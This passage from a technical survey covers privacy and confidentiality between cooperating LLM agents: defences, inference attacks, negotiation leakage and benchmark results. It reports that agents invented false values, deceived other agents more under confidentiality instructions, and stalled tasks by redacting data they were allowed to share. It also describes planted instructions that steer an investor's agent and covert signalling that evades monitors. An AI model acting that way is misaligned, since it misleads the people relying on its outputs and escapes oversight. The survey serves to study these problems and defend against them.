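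On travel tasks, the abstraction firewall, which blurs private data, cut GPT-5's privacy failure rate from 88.5% to 29.3% when used alone. The language firewall, which removes persuasive language from incoming messages, cut it to 20.7% alone, and the two together cut it to 7.8%. Filtering incoming messages therefore protected private data at least as well as blurring the data did.

An adapted AirGapAgent failed against 67.3% of the same kind of attack, compared with 5.5% for the two firewalls together. The abstraction firewall alone is a fairer comparison because it is also a single defence. It failed against 29.3%, less than half the AirGapAgent rate, although that figure comes from twice as many user profiles. AirGapAgent did much better in its original tests, where an outsider could ask only one question. Planning a whole trip makes far more of a person's data relevant, and an outsider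 can ask for it over many turns.

Most of the remaining privacy failures came from rules that allowed too much detail. An agent mentioned "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Sometimes a permitted field contained free text with extra details, such as a claims history that listed specific equipment and amounts. Vague facts can also identify a person when combined, such as a region, a family structure and a rare allergy.

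The language firewall doesn't detect lies. An offer of a five-star hotel in central Paris for 30 euros a night passes every check if the price is a valid number, and removing the sales talk may remove a clue that the offer is false. The method also needs a subject with a predictable vocabulary. Travel has one, but two agents writing software together would need so many free-text fields that the firewall would either hide useful content or let planted text through.

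### Computing an answer from two owners' secrets

In the designs described so far, something on the owner's side reads all the data, and an outsider receives a reduced answer. This doesn't work when the answer depends on two owners' secrets and neither may see the other's. Suppose the company will pay a contractor at most 45,000, and the contractor will accept no less than 38,000. Both want to know whether a deal is possible before revealing their limits. They could use one of four methods.

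| Method | What both sides must trust | Main cost or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | The mathematics and, in some versions, that participants don't collude | Cost grows with the size of the calculation |
| Private set intersection | The same, and that the other side enters an honest list | Matches only identical or nearly identical entries |
| Attested hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the program it runs | Special hardware, and code that both sides can inspect |
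| A trusted model | The model's competence and the system around it | One model run, after both sides agree on the model, the prompt and the permitted answers |

**Secure multi-party computation** lets participants calculate an agreed function while learning nothing except the result. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes garbled circuits, the usual method for two parties. The parties write the function as a circuit of simple logic gates. The company encrypts each gate's table of possible results, along with its own input. The contractor obtains the keys that match its input through a procedure that hides its choice from the company. The contractor then works through the encrypted circuit to an encrypted result, which the company's key opens.

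The result can still give away the inputs. If it is "yes, a deal is possible", the company learns that the contractor's minimum is at most 45,000, and the contractor learns that the company's maximum is at least 38,000. If the two instead calculate a fair price halfway between their limits, the result is 41,500. The company can double that and subtract its own limit:

2 × 41,500 − 45,000 = 38,000.

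The function's output reveals the contractor's minimum even though the cryptography worked perfectly. Choosing the function is therefore a declassification decision, and it requires answering the same four questions as for the wage total. The calculation also doesn't check that the inputs are true.

Small calculations like this one take little compute, but language models are currently far too large to run practically under such encryption. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites reported times of hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, a 50-token reply would take almost three hours.

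**Private set intersection** is a special case in which two parties find the entries their lists share. Ben's and Chloe's agents could use it to find the hours when both are free without exchanging calendars. But if Chloe's agent claims to be free in all 40 hours, it learns all of Ben's free slots, and its estimate of the probability that he is on dialysis returns to 33%. A calculation that returned one random shared slot would limit that estimate to the 1.4% in the earlier table.

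### Bargaining inside attested hardware

Hardware that can attest to which software it is running can also isolate a program from the rest of the computer and encrypt its memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read the data. Both parties check that the agreed program is running, then send it their secrets over encrypted connections. This is much faster than garbled circuits. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues still considered such hardware inefficient and often impractical for large models. Duddu and He write that the major cloud providers now offer graphics processors with this protection. Both papers warn of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a computer's timing or power use. Duddu and He exclude these attacks from their security claims.

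Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply the hardware to an old problem in economics. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. In their proposal, each side sends an agent into the protected environment, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents negotiate. If both accept, the investor receives the idea and the inventor receives the money. If either declines, the system deletes the session. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a follow-up, describes the exchange as a single transaction, so the investor can't get the idea without paying and the inventor can't get the money without handing over the idea.

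Suppose an idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps 40, and the investor gets nothing. Inside the hardware, the agents split the extra 60 equally, which leaves the inventor with 70 and the investor with 30.

Stephenson and colleagues accept that someone may break the hardware. They propose dividing the secret among several hardware providers so that at least k of them would have to collude to steal it. Each colluder would gain an equal share of the idea's value ω if nobody caught them, and would pay a penalty C if somebody did. If each break-in has an independent chance p of detection, stealing doesn't pay as long as

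(1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × C.

With three colluders, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 1 million, the hardware can protect an idea worth up to 21 million. This figure follows the paper's final formula. An intermediate line counts the group as caught only if all three break-ins are detected, which would give about 430,000. The higher figure assumes that each break-in is detected independently, so a single undetectable flaw in a chip that all three providers use would remove most of the protection.

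The proposal is an economic model, and nobody tested it on real inventions. It also depends on agents being able to judge an idea. An invention's description could contain planted instructions for the investor's agent to pay the maximum, and the hardware would not stop the agent from obeying. Stephenson and colleagues suggest limiting the damage from such errors by capping what the investor's agent can spend and letting the seller's agent reject a poor offer.

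### A model that reads both sides

Garbled circuits require an exactly specified function, and many questions between agents can't be expressed as one. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of research groups that want to know whether they are working on the same problem without revealing their ideas. They propose that a language model read both sides' notes and return only "yes" or "no". The participants agree in advance on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model must retain nothing between uses, and the participants need a way to check that the system follows the agreed rules, which attested hardware can partly provide.

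The restricted output limits the leak to one yes-or-no fact per question, whatever the model has read, but it doesn't make the answer correct. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check 1,000 solutions to a puzzle about colouring networks. It was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct solutions. Newer models may do much better. The same model was more often correct when it wrote code to check a solution, so it may be better to have a model write the program and ordinary software run it.

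Many tasks need a fuller answer than "yes" or "no", but a model that writes free text can quote what it has read. To prevent this, Duddu and He train the model not to repeat sensitive inputs and use a monitor to rewrite any answer that still contains them. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than 6 percentage points on other tasks. But they define confidentiality as keeping sensitive inputs out of the answer, so an answer that lets a reader infer a sensitive input without stating it may still pass.

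Errors are also harder to notice when nobody can see all the data. In an illustration by Duddu and He, three parties ask which classes of drugs with a bleeding risk they all prescribe. Alice lists warfarin and aspirin, Bob lists clopidogrel and naproxen, and Charlie lists heparin and diclofenac. The model answer is "Anticoagulants and NSAIDs" (NSAIDs are a group of painkillers). Clopidogrel prevents clots differently and isn't an anticoagulant, so the strictly correct answer is NSAIDs alone. Only Bob could discover the mistake from his own list.

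## What can a peer infer when no single message reveals the secret?

Suppose the project-manager agent asks for the team's total monthly pay and receives the figure 41,000. Later it asks for the total without Eva, perhaps to plan for her holiday, and receives 29,000. It can now calculate her pay:

41,000 − 29,000 = 12,000.

Neither message contains a salary, and both are totals of the kind that Payroll approved, so a monitor that checks each message alone would pass both. Labels don't help either. If both totals carry the label {Payroll: personnel, manager}, so does their difference, which is Eva's pay, and the rules would let the project-manager agent read it. To prevent this, the monitor has to consider what the peer has already received.

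### Minimum group sizes, query budgets and noise

The database version of the wage rule allows only totals that cover at least five people, so it would block the figure of 29,000. But it fails when the team changes. If Finn joins on 7,000 a month, the total rises from 41,000 to 48,000. The rule allows both totals because each covers at least five people, and the difference between them is Finn's pay.

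Payroll could also require any two groups to differ by at least two people, but a peer can get around that with three totals. If Ana and Ben together earn 14,500, Ana and Chloe 16,500, and Ben and Chloe 14,000, then Ana earns

(14,500 + 16,500 − 14,000) / 2 = 8,500.

The same trick works with larger groups. In a team of six, the totals for all six possible groups of five reveal everyone's pay.

The monitor can check totals exactly. It treats each released total as an equation with the salaries as unknowns, and refuses a new total if the equations would then determine anyone's pay. The decision depends only on whose pay is in each total, not on the amounts, so a refusal reveals nothing about pay. However, the check doesn't account for what a peer has learned elsewhere, such as Ben's salary if the peer is his own assistant.

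A query budget limits how many answers a peer may receive. Allowing one total per quarter would stop the subtraction that exposed Eva's pay, but if Finn joins between quarters, subtracting one quarter's total from the next would still expose his. The limit also has to cover all peers together. Otherwise, the project-manager agent could ask for one total and a helper agent for the other. But with a shared limit, one busy agent can use up everybody's answers.

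The third remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any answer. In its basic form, for any two pay tables x and x′ that differ in one person's pay, and any set S of possible answers,

Pr[answer from x is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from x′ is in S].

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. A standard method adds noise whose average size is the most that one person could change the total, divided by ε. If monthly pay can be anything from 0 to 15,000 and ε is 1, the average error in a monthly total is 15,000. For a team of five with a quarterly wage cost of 123,000, the average error over the quarter is 45,000, which makes the figure useless for a budget. The method works well for large groups. In a company of 5,000 people with the same average pay, monthly pay totals 41 million, so an error of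 15,000 is less than 0.04%.

A peer can also average out fresh noise by asking the same question repeatedly. The values of ε for separate answers therefore add up, and a system that uses noise still needs a budget for their total. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 use as much of that budget as one answer at ε = 1, but each of the ten has ten times the noise.

For the wage request, it would be more practical to release one exact total per team per quarter and refuse every other grouping. Payroll would also have to withhold a new total if only one person had joined or left the team since the previous total.

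### Fragments held by several agents

A peer can also combine answers from agents that each hold a harmless piece of the secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of a customer, John. One agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. By asking all three, a peer learns that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. He is probably worried about his heart, which no agent could have told from its own records.

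The researchers built 119 scenarios of this kind, pairing harmful inferences with harmless ones that also required several agents' data. The questioner ran on Qwen3-32B and received a correct plan listing what to ask each agent. A real attacker would have to work out that plan, so the results approximate an upper bound on leakage, though a stronger model might extract more with the same plan.

The agents holding the data used one of six defences:

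- **Reasoning only:** the agent thinks step by step about each question, using only its own data.
- **List:** it also knows which combination of facts would be dangerous.
- **List and history:** it also sees earlier questions.
- **Theory of mind:** it also estimates what the questioner already knows and is trying to find out.
- **Self-voting:** it judges each question several times and refuses if any verdict is to block.
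- **Consensus:** the agents pool their records of questions and answers, then vote, and a single vote to block is enough.

In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmful cases in which the questioner failed to get the secret, and the second is the share of harmless tasks it completed.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
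| List | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| List and history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Consensus | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

(The abstract says that reasoning alone blocked about 39% of sensitive queries, but the table gives that figure for Gemini with the list and history.)

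With reasoning only, Qwen and Gemini offered no visible protection. The questioner got the secret from Qwen agents in 68.9% of harmful cases and completed the same share of harmless tasks. The first figure in each cell also counts cases where the questioner made a mistake, so the remaining 31.1% of harmful cases may include few real refusals.

Patil and colleagues conclude that consensus gives the best balance, measured as the average of the two figures, but this is true only for Gemini. Self-voting scored slightly higher for Qwen (78.7% compared with 78.4%), and the list and history scored slightly higher for GPT-5 (78.0% compared with 77.2%). These gaps are too small to rank the methods. A clearer result is that a record of earlier questions raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 75.9% to 92.1% with almost no loss of harmless work, while Qwen gained nothing from the same record.

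Every defence except the first requires someone to list the dangerous combinations in advance. Someone can foresee that two payroll totals differing by one person are dangerous, but would find it harder to foresee what purchases and insurance claims reveal together. The consensus defence also copies each agent's past answers to the others, so an attacker who compromises one voting agent can collect the fragments that the defence is supposed to keep apart.

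### What a refusal reveals

Suppose the project-manager agent asks whether anyone on the team has resigned. In 5% of teams someone has, and the personnel agent must keep it confidential. If it answers "no" when nobody has resigned and "I can't discuss that" when somebody has, the refusal means yes. If it also refuses in a tenth of the teams where nobody has resigned, a refusal still raises the probability of a resignation from 5% to

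5 / (5 + 9.5) ≈ 34%.

The probability stays at 5% only if the agent refuses every time. The personnel agent therefore has to answer every question about resignations with the same words, "I can neither confirm nor deny that," whatever the truth. The delay has to be the same too, because an agent that looks in the file only when there is something to find may take longer to reply in those cases. If people know the rule covers the whole subject, the reply reveals only that the company keeps resignations confidential.

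The drawback is that 95 out of 100 teams can't get a harmless "no" that would help them plan. Even one exception to the rule can also make later refusals informative. If the agent tells one manager that nobody has resigned, the next manager who gets a refusal has reason to suspect that someone has.

Agents often give the secret away when they explain why they are declining something. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents chose between two tasks and knew from private messages about a preference not to work with a colleague called Bob. Of the 135 agents that pursued the second task, 41 (30%) disclosed this preference, usually as the reason they couldn't take the first. They had been instructed not to disclose personal information, and at the start of a run they usually reasoned correctly about what to keep private. With added confidentiality instructions, agents kept the preference private but deceived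 others more. A standard refusal that requires no reason would let an agent keep the secret without lying.

### When silence is bad news

A uniform refusal is hard to maintain if some agents benefit from answering. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that private information then tends to come out, a result now called unravelling.

Suppose audited records show that five contractors deliver 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of their work on time, respectively. Each contractor's agent can show or withhold the contractor's record, but can't fake it. The buyer's agent knows the five figures but not which contractor has which, so it values each contractor whose record is withheld at the average of the withheld figures.

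1. If all five are silent, that average is 80%. The contractors with 90% and 100% do better by showing their records.
2. The average for the other three is now 70%, so the contractor with 80% shows its record too.
3. The average falls to 65%, and the contractor with 70% follows.
4. Only the contractor with 60% is left, and its silence reveals its record.

The argument needs several conditions, and a company that wants to keep a secret can look for one that doesn't hold.

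The buyer has to know that the contractor has a record to show. If half of all contractors have never had an audit, and the rest are spread evenly over the five figures, the buyer can't tell silent contractors with 60% or 70% from unaudited ones. The average for silent contractors is then about 76%, so neither gains by showing its record. Disclosure also has to be free. If showing a record costs a contractor the equivalent of six percentage points, the one with 70% would end up with 64%, which is less than the 65% it gets by staying silent.

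To infer a bad record from a contractor's silence, the buyer must be able to verify the record, since otherwise every contractor could claim 100%. The buyer must also know which answer would be bad news. Low wages might please a customer but suggest to a recruiter that the staff would be easy to hire away, so silence about wages doesn't reveal whether they are high or low.

Unravelling may also fail to start if the buyer makes only a yes-or-no decision. Suppose it approves any contractor it expects to deliver at least 75% on time. If all five are silent, it expects 80% from each and approves them all, so even the contractor with a perfect record gains nothing by showing it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies when a sender that chooses what to show after learning the facts can do as well as one that committed to a rule beforehand. When the receiver has only two options,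 at least one of the best outcomes under commitment also satisfies the incentives of a sender that hasn't committed. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) also treats the payoff from commitment as the upper limit, and identifies conditions under which a sender can reach it by withholding.

A company can prevent unravelling by writing a rule against disclosure into its agent's software in advance. A contractor that decides before its audit never to show the result gives up the advantage of a good record, but its silence then reveals nothing about the record. This works only if the buyer believes that the rule was fixed in advance.

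### Revealing a secret only on conditions

Agents sometimes stay silent because the other side could exploit the answer. In the earlier negotiation, the company would pay up to 45,000 and the contractor would accept 38,000. If the company reveals its limit first, the contractor can demand all 45,000.

In 2023, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a solution for agents that can inspect each other's programs: an agent reveals its private information only if the other agent's program is committed to acceptable behaviour in return. Here, each agent could reveal its limit only to a program that will reveal its own and then settle halfway, at 41,500. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach efficient agreements without a mediator.

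This also partly answers the unravelling argument. An agent with such a rule may stay silent because the other program failed its conditions, so its silence is weaker evidence of bad news. But each agent needs a way to verify what the other reveals, or the company could falsely claim that its limit is 40,000 and settle at 39,000.

The main practical objection is that the agents must expose their programs. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that agents' commitments may be incompatible. Language models make this harder because nobody can reliably predict from a model's code and weights how it will use a secret. A short settlement program that takes two limits and returns their midpoint would be much easier to inspect.

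### What concessions reveal

In their August 2026 framework for agents that work across organisations, Reid and colleagues warn that a peer can draw inferences from "patterns of refusal and concession". Leakage builds up over many messages, so they consider controls on individual messages only a partial solution. They also mention agents that reveal a private commitment when they justify their actions, as the agents in *Trilemma* did. They report no measurements of their own on this point. Agents can also signal to each other covertly, for example through word choice or the timing of bids, and a monitor may not notice.

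A series of concessions can reveal a negotiator's limit even if no single offer does. Suppose the company's agent offers 35,000, then 40,000, 42,500 and 43,750. Each increase is half the previous one, so the offers are approaching 45,000. The contractor would have accepted 40,000, but it can now hold out for nearly 5,000 more.

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations in which an agent had a private budget between $2,000 and $8,000. Three kinds of prediction model estimated the budget from the offers. They came within about $300 in 82% to 83% of cases, while always guessing the middle of the range would do so in about 10%.

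Rani's defence adds random noise to each offer, with a spread of

σₜ = σ_max × (1 − t/T)^β

in round t of T, where σ_max sets the largest spread and β sets how quickly it shrinks. Early offers vary a lot and later ones settle down so that the two sides can agree. With noise, the prediction models succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and they took about 1.4 times as long.

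The defence is probably weaker than these figures suggest. The prediction models were trained only on negotiations without noise, and a model also trained on noisy offers would likely predict better. The models also only observed the negotiations, while a real opponent could choose its own offers to test the limit.

The formal privacy guarantee has gaps too. The privacy loss in a round is inversely proportional to the noise, so it grows without limit as the noise approaches zero in the last round. Rani uses a theorem that gives a tighter bound on the total loss over many rounds, but that bound still grows without limit if the loss in a single round does. The proof also assumes that the agent caps its offers at a public figure, but the tested agent caps them at its private budget, so an offer that reaches the cap reveals the budget. Rani acknowledges this risk.

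A simpler defence is to choose the offers without using the limit. The company's agent could follow a fixed schedule, such as 35,000, 37,000 and 39,000, then stop. The offers would reveal nothing about the 45,000 limit, but the company would miss every deal that costs between 39,000 and 45,000.

### Where a message will travel next

A disclosure can also be harmless when the first agent receives it but harmful when later agents do. In *Judging Before Propagation*, Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026) introduce Task-Graph Contextual Integrity, which considers where data will go next as well as what each recipient already has. It uses a map of the planned work that shows each agent's task and which agents will pass messages to each other. Before an item leaves memory, a language model checks every transfer on its planned route against contextual integrity. The item may travel the whole route only if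 every transfer passes.

Suppose the project-manager agent will use the wage total in a budget and then send a work plan to the contractor's agent. The system has two ways to handle this:

- **Full-Scope** withholds the total from the project-manager agent because it could reach the contractor later. The budget then lacks its wage figure.
- **Auto-Region** releases the total to the project-manager agent but filters it out of that agent's messages to the contractor.

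The record of what each recipient has already received is meant to stop a recipient from working out a secret by subtracting one figure from another. If the project-manager agent already has the total of 41,000, the judge should refuse to release 29,000. The record also includes items that an agent may receive but hasn't received yet, which can cause unnecessary refusals.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 144 cases from healthcare, finance, personnel work and everyday life. Each case had four agents, one or two of them compromised, and 30 items in memory, but the task needed only seven. Each case included two pairs of facts that were sensitive when combined. The table gives averages for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. The count of improper disclosures includes repeats. The questions were multiple choice with four options.

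| Method | Improper disclosures per run | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| Check the first recipient and its history | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| Check every transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 77.9% |

Checking every transfer as it happens allowed at least four times as many leaks as checking the route in advance, although in principle both should catch the same ones. One likely reason is that an agent may reword data after receiving it, so a later check has to recognise the data in a new form. Full-Scope avoids this problem because the agent never receives the data. It also reduced the distinct improper items that reached compromised agents from 2.90 to 0.16 per run.

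The results depend on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge, correct answers fell from 81.0% without protection to 68.4% with Auto-Region and 62.2% with Full-Scope. The researchers also couldn't compare their method with the most similar ones, including OCELOT, which limits how much an agent can leak over a whole task, because none had a public version.

The method assumes that the map stays the same throughout the task, so it doesn't yet support agents that change their plans. It also doesn't cover information that agents hide inside permitted messages.

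## How much cooperation does confidentiality cost?

A rule that stops an agent from leaking data can also stop it from finishing its work. FIDES completed fewer tasks with label checks on, while agents protected by Maris still completed at least 95%. In *MAGPIE*, groups that leaked little rarely reached agreement. To measure how much confidentiality itself reduces cooperation, researchers have to give the same agents the same tasks with and without secrets to keep.

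Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *PAC-BENCH*, using 100 scenarios that people had checked. In each, two agents with different owners have up to 20 turns to produce something together, such as a document or table. Each agent has private data and one privacy rule, which for the personnel agent might be to reveal no individual salaries.

The researchers tested all 16 ordered pairings of four models and had language models score the conversations. Partial scores give credit for each requirement the agents meet (a job has about four) and for each message that follows the rules. One strict score counts only conversations in which the agents met every requirement, and the other counts only those in which they broke no rule. The joint score counts conversations that pass both strict tests.

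The table averages each starting model's results over its four partners. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model that starts | Requirements met, without → with rules | Jobs fully completed, without → with rules | Conversations without a leak | Completed without a leak | Completion rate in leak-free conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7% → 89.6% | 81.8% → 71.3% | 74.0% | 54.3% | 73% |
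| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 77.6% → 71.8% | 51.0% → 41.3% | 71.0% | 30.3% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% → 48.1% | 31.8% → 33.3% | 67.5% | 19.8% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.6% → 65.8% | 39.3% → 46.3% | 69.5% | 18.5% | 27% |

With privacy rules, agents met fewer requirements whichever model started the conversation, but the share of fully completed jobs fell for two of the models and rose for the other two. Completed jobs can rise while requirements met fall. For example, agents that meet three of four requirements on each of two jobs have met 75% of the requirements but completed neither job. If they instead meet all four on one job and one on the other, they have met 62.5% of the requirements and completed half the jobs. The rises may also be partly due to chance. With about 400 conversations per figure, Llama's rise of 1.5 points is too small to mean much, and Qwen's rise of 7 points is of borderline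 statistical significance.

Park and colleagues conclude that privacy rules "substantially degrade" collaboration. The effect on completed jobs is smaller than that suggests, partly because agents broke the rules in about 30% of conversations, so confidentiality didn't limit their cooperation there. The last column counts only conversations without leaks. In these, job completion was lower than without rules by about 8 points for GPT-5.1 and Claude, 3 for Llama and 13 for Qwen. These are rough estimates, because agents may have found it easier to keep secrets in some jobs than in others.

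### Success and secrecy in the same conversation

An agent that completes its task in 76% of conversations and keeps its secrets in 73% could do both in anywhere from 49% to 73% of them. If task completion and secrecy were independent, it would do both in about 55% (0.76 × 0.73). A rate well below that suggests that the agent often completed its task by leaking.

| Model paired with itself | Job completed | No leak | Both | Product |
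|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76% | 73% | 56% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33% | 71% | 24% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | 66% | 6% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 68% | 15% | 29% |

For GPT-5.1 and Claude, completing the job and keeping secrets were roughly unrelated. Qwen did both about half as often as it would have if the two were unrelated. Of the 42 jobs that two Qwen agents completed, only 15 (36%) were free of leaks. The same gap appears with every partner when Qwen starts.

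Some of Qwen's figures can't be right, though. When Qwen started the conversation with GPT-5.1, the paper's table gives 64% of jobs completed and 71% of conversations without a leak. At least 35% must then have passed both tests (64 + 71 − 100), but the reported joint score is 30%. Qwen's partial privacy score (60.3) is also lower than its strict score (69.5), although strict scores are normally lower. Both oddities would disappear if Qwen leaked more often than its strict score indicates. In that case the products for Qwen are too high and its completion rate in leak-free conversations is too low. The count of 15 clean successes out of 42 doesn't depend on the strict privacy score, so it is better evidence that Qwen's success often came with leakage.

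### Early leaks, vague answers and invented details

Park and colleagues describe three common failures, the first of which is leaking early. In 720 conversations with the lowest possible privacy score, 30% of the agents first leaked in turn one and 75% within the first three turns. This agrees with the earlier studies, in which most leaks came at the start.

The second is being too vague. The researchers examined 100 conversations in which agents hadn't completed the job. In 35 of them, an agent had replaced necessary information with a placeholder such as "REDACTED". The partner asks for the missing value, receives another placeholder, and the two run out of turns. A personnel agent would fail this way if it replied that the wage cost was "[confidential]" when it was allowed to send the total.

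The third failure is inventing details, which happened in 41 of the same 100 conversations. An agent that couldn't share a protected value supplied a false one instead of saying it couldn't answer. Of the three failures, this one is the most harmful to the other agent. If the personnel agent refuses to give a total, the project-manager agent's budget is visibly incomplete, but a made-up total of 118,000 makes the budget look complete when it is wrong by 5,000.

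A language model judged whether the privacy rules had caused each invention, and the paper doesn't report how often agents invent details without such rules. The two counts may also overlap. So the figures show that vague and invented answers are common when jobs fail, but they don't measure how many of those jobs would have succeeded without the rules.

### Instructions and partners

When Park and colleagues removed explicit instructions to protect privacy, the share of conversations without a leak fell by 14.3 points and the joint score by 6.6. Telling agents to reason step by step about the privacy rules made almost no difference, raising the partial privacy score by 1.4 points but lowering the strict score by 1.2 and the joint score by 0.8. The researchers give no task scores for these variants, so it isn't clear how much of the loss of cooperation comes from the instructions.

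The choice of partner also matters. Llama completed 6% of jobs without a leak when paired with itself, but 43% when it started a conversation with GPT-5.1. Park and colleagues emphasise the agent that starts, and the averages support them, since the joint score varies by about 36 points with the starting model and by 18 with the partner. They attribute GPT-5.1's results to its habit of proposing a structure for the solution early.

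To test whether speaking first explains the difference, they told the second agent to propose the structure instead. The joint score fell by 7.5 points when GPT-5.1 started and rose by 5 when Qwen did. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 80 conversations per model. If so, these changes amount to six and four conversations and may be due to chance.

Privacy rules also changed how often agents asked questions. When only one agent had a rule, 58% of its messages contained a question, while its partner never asked one. When both had rules, both asked questions in about half their messages, took longer to meet the requirements, and left more of them unmet.

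Hostile partners lowered the joint score by about one point for GPT-5.1 and Claude, but from 19.8% to 6.0% for Llama and from 18.5% to 7.7% for Qwen. In another test, where agents had to produce real files with software tools, GPT-5.1 completed only 14% of jobs, and 8.4% without a leak. Tool errors ended 23% of its runs, but excluding those runs raises the two figures only to 18.2% and 10.9%. The researchers report no tool-use results without privacy rules, so this test doesn't show how much confidentiality reduced the completion rate.

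### Does trust make agents leak?

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that trust helps agents cooperate but also makes them leak more. If an agent is asked for wage data, for example, they expect it to give only the team's total at low trust, to add averages by role at default trust, and to send names and salaries at high trust. A company that lets agents share more with trusted peers, to regain cooperation lost to confidentiality, might therefore also increase leaks.

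Most of their 19 test scenarios concern passwords or other secrets at a gold company, on a deep-sea expedition or in a Mars colony, but none involves a wage request. One agent holds the secret and another asks for it or for something related. The researchers ran 1,488 conversations with four models, three software frameworks and three trust levels (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9).

They use two measures. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the agent reveals more than the minimum necessary information. Authorisation drift is the variance of that rate across the trust levels:

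drift = average of (rate at each trust level − mean rate)².

For GPT, the rates are 5%, 34% and 41%, with a mean of 26.7%, so the drift is

(0.217² + 0.073² + 0.143²) / 3 ≈ 0.024.

The paper presents positive drift as evidence for its theory. But drift is a variance, which can never be negative, and a positive value shows only that the rate changed. Rates that fell from 41% to 5% as trust rose would give the same 0.024, so the direction of the change has to be read from the rates themselves.

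The table gives results for one framework, AgentScope, including two defences that the researchers tested on DeepSeek and Llama.

| Model and defence | Low trust | Default trust | High trust | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek, secret split among agents | 21% | 30% | 39% | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek, guardian agent | 10% | 33% | 40% | 0.017 |
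| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |
| Llama 3 8B, secret split among agents | 15% | 25% | 38% | 0.009 |
| Llama 3 8B, guardian agent | 9% | 24% | 36% | 0.013 |

Every model revealed more as trust rose, but at least part of this comes from how the researchers set trust. The published prompts tell the agent either "You don't trust Jay at all" or "You trust Jay very much". A model that shares more with Jay in the second case is doing roughly what its instructions imply. The paper also describes a gate that becomes less strict as trust rises, and a second function that controls whether the agent adds details about individuals. If the software applied these functions, the increase in leakage was partly built in. Xu, Qi and colleagues did not record what the two functions did, leaving that to future work, so nobody can separate their effect from the model's own response.

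A better test would keep the disclosure rules fixed and vary only the evidence about the peer, such as its past conduct. That would show whether trusting a peer makes an agent less likely to follow rules that still apply.

The paper offers even less evidence that trust improves cooperation. It reports that Llama's task success rises to 0.71 at high trust, from 0.05 and 0.22 at the two lower levels, but these are exactly its over-exposure rates, and the paper gives no separate measurements of task success. In some scenarios, revealing the secret is also the obvious way to do the job. In one, a manager needs an employee's help to save gold from a burning warehouse. GPT never gave the employee the secret code at the lowest trust level but always did at the two higher levels. The strictest version of the over-exposure measure counts any disclosure of sensitive data, even if giving the code was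 the right decision.

The framework mattered about as much as trust. At low trust, DeepSeek over-exposed data in 12% of conversations in AgentScope, 26% in LangGraph and 38% in AutoGen. The published results cover six of the twelve combinations of model and framework. There were only about four conversations for each scenario and trust level, so small differences are unreliable.

### Splitting a secret or adding a guardian

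The first defence divides a secret among several agents so that a minimum number of them must combine their pieces to recover it. For example, any two of three agents could reconstruct a warehouse code, but one alone could not reveal it. The agents also check each other's decisions. Dividing the secret suits passwords better than payroll, where the personnel agent has to add up the salaries to answer.

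Splitting secrets reduced over-exposure at high trust from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama. At low trust, it raised over-exposure by 9 and 10 points, respectively. Xu, Qi and colleagues attribute this increase to extra messages that contained no personal data but still counted as slight exposure. If so, some of what they measure as leakage is harmless.

The rise in leakage at low trust also makes the defence look better when measured by drift. DeepSeek's drift fell by 79%, partly because leakage at low trust moved closer to leakage at high trust. If the low-trust rate had stayed at 12%, drift would have fallen by only about 53%, even though the system would have leaked less. Drift should therefore never be the only measure of a defence.

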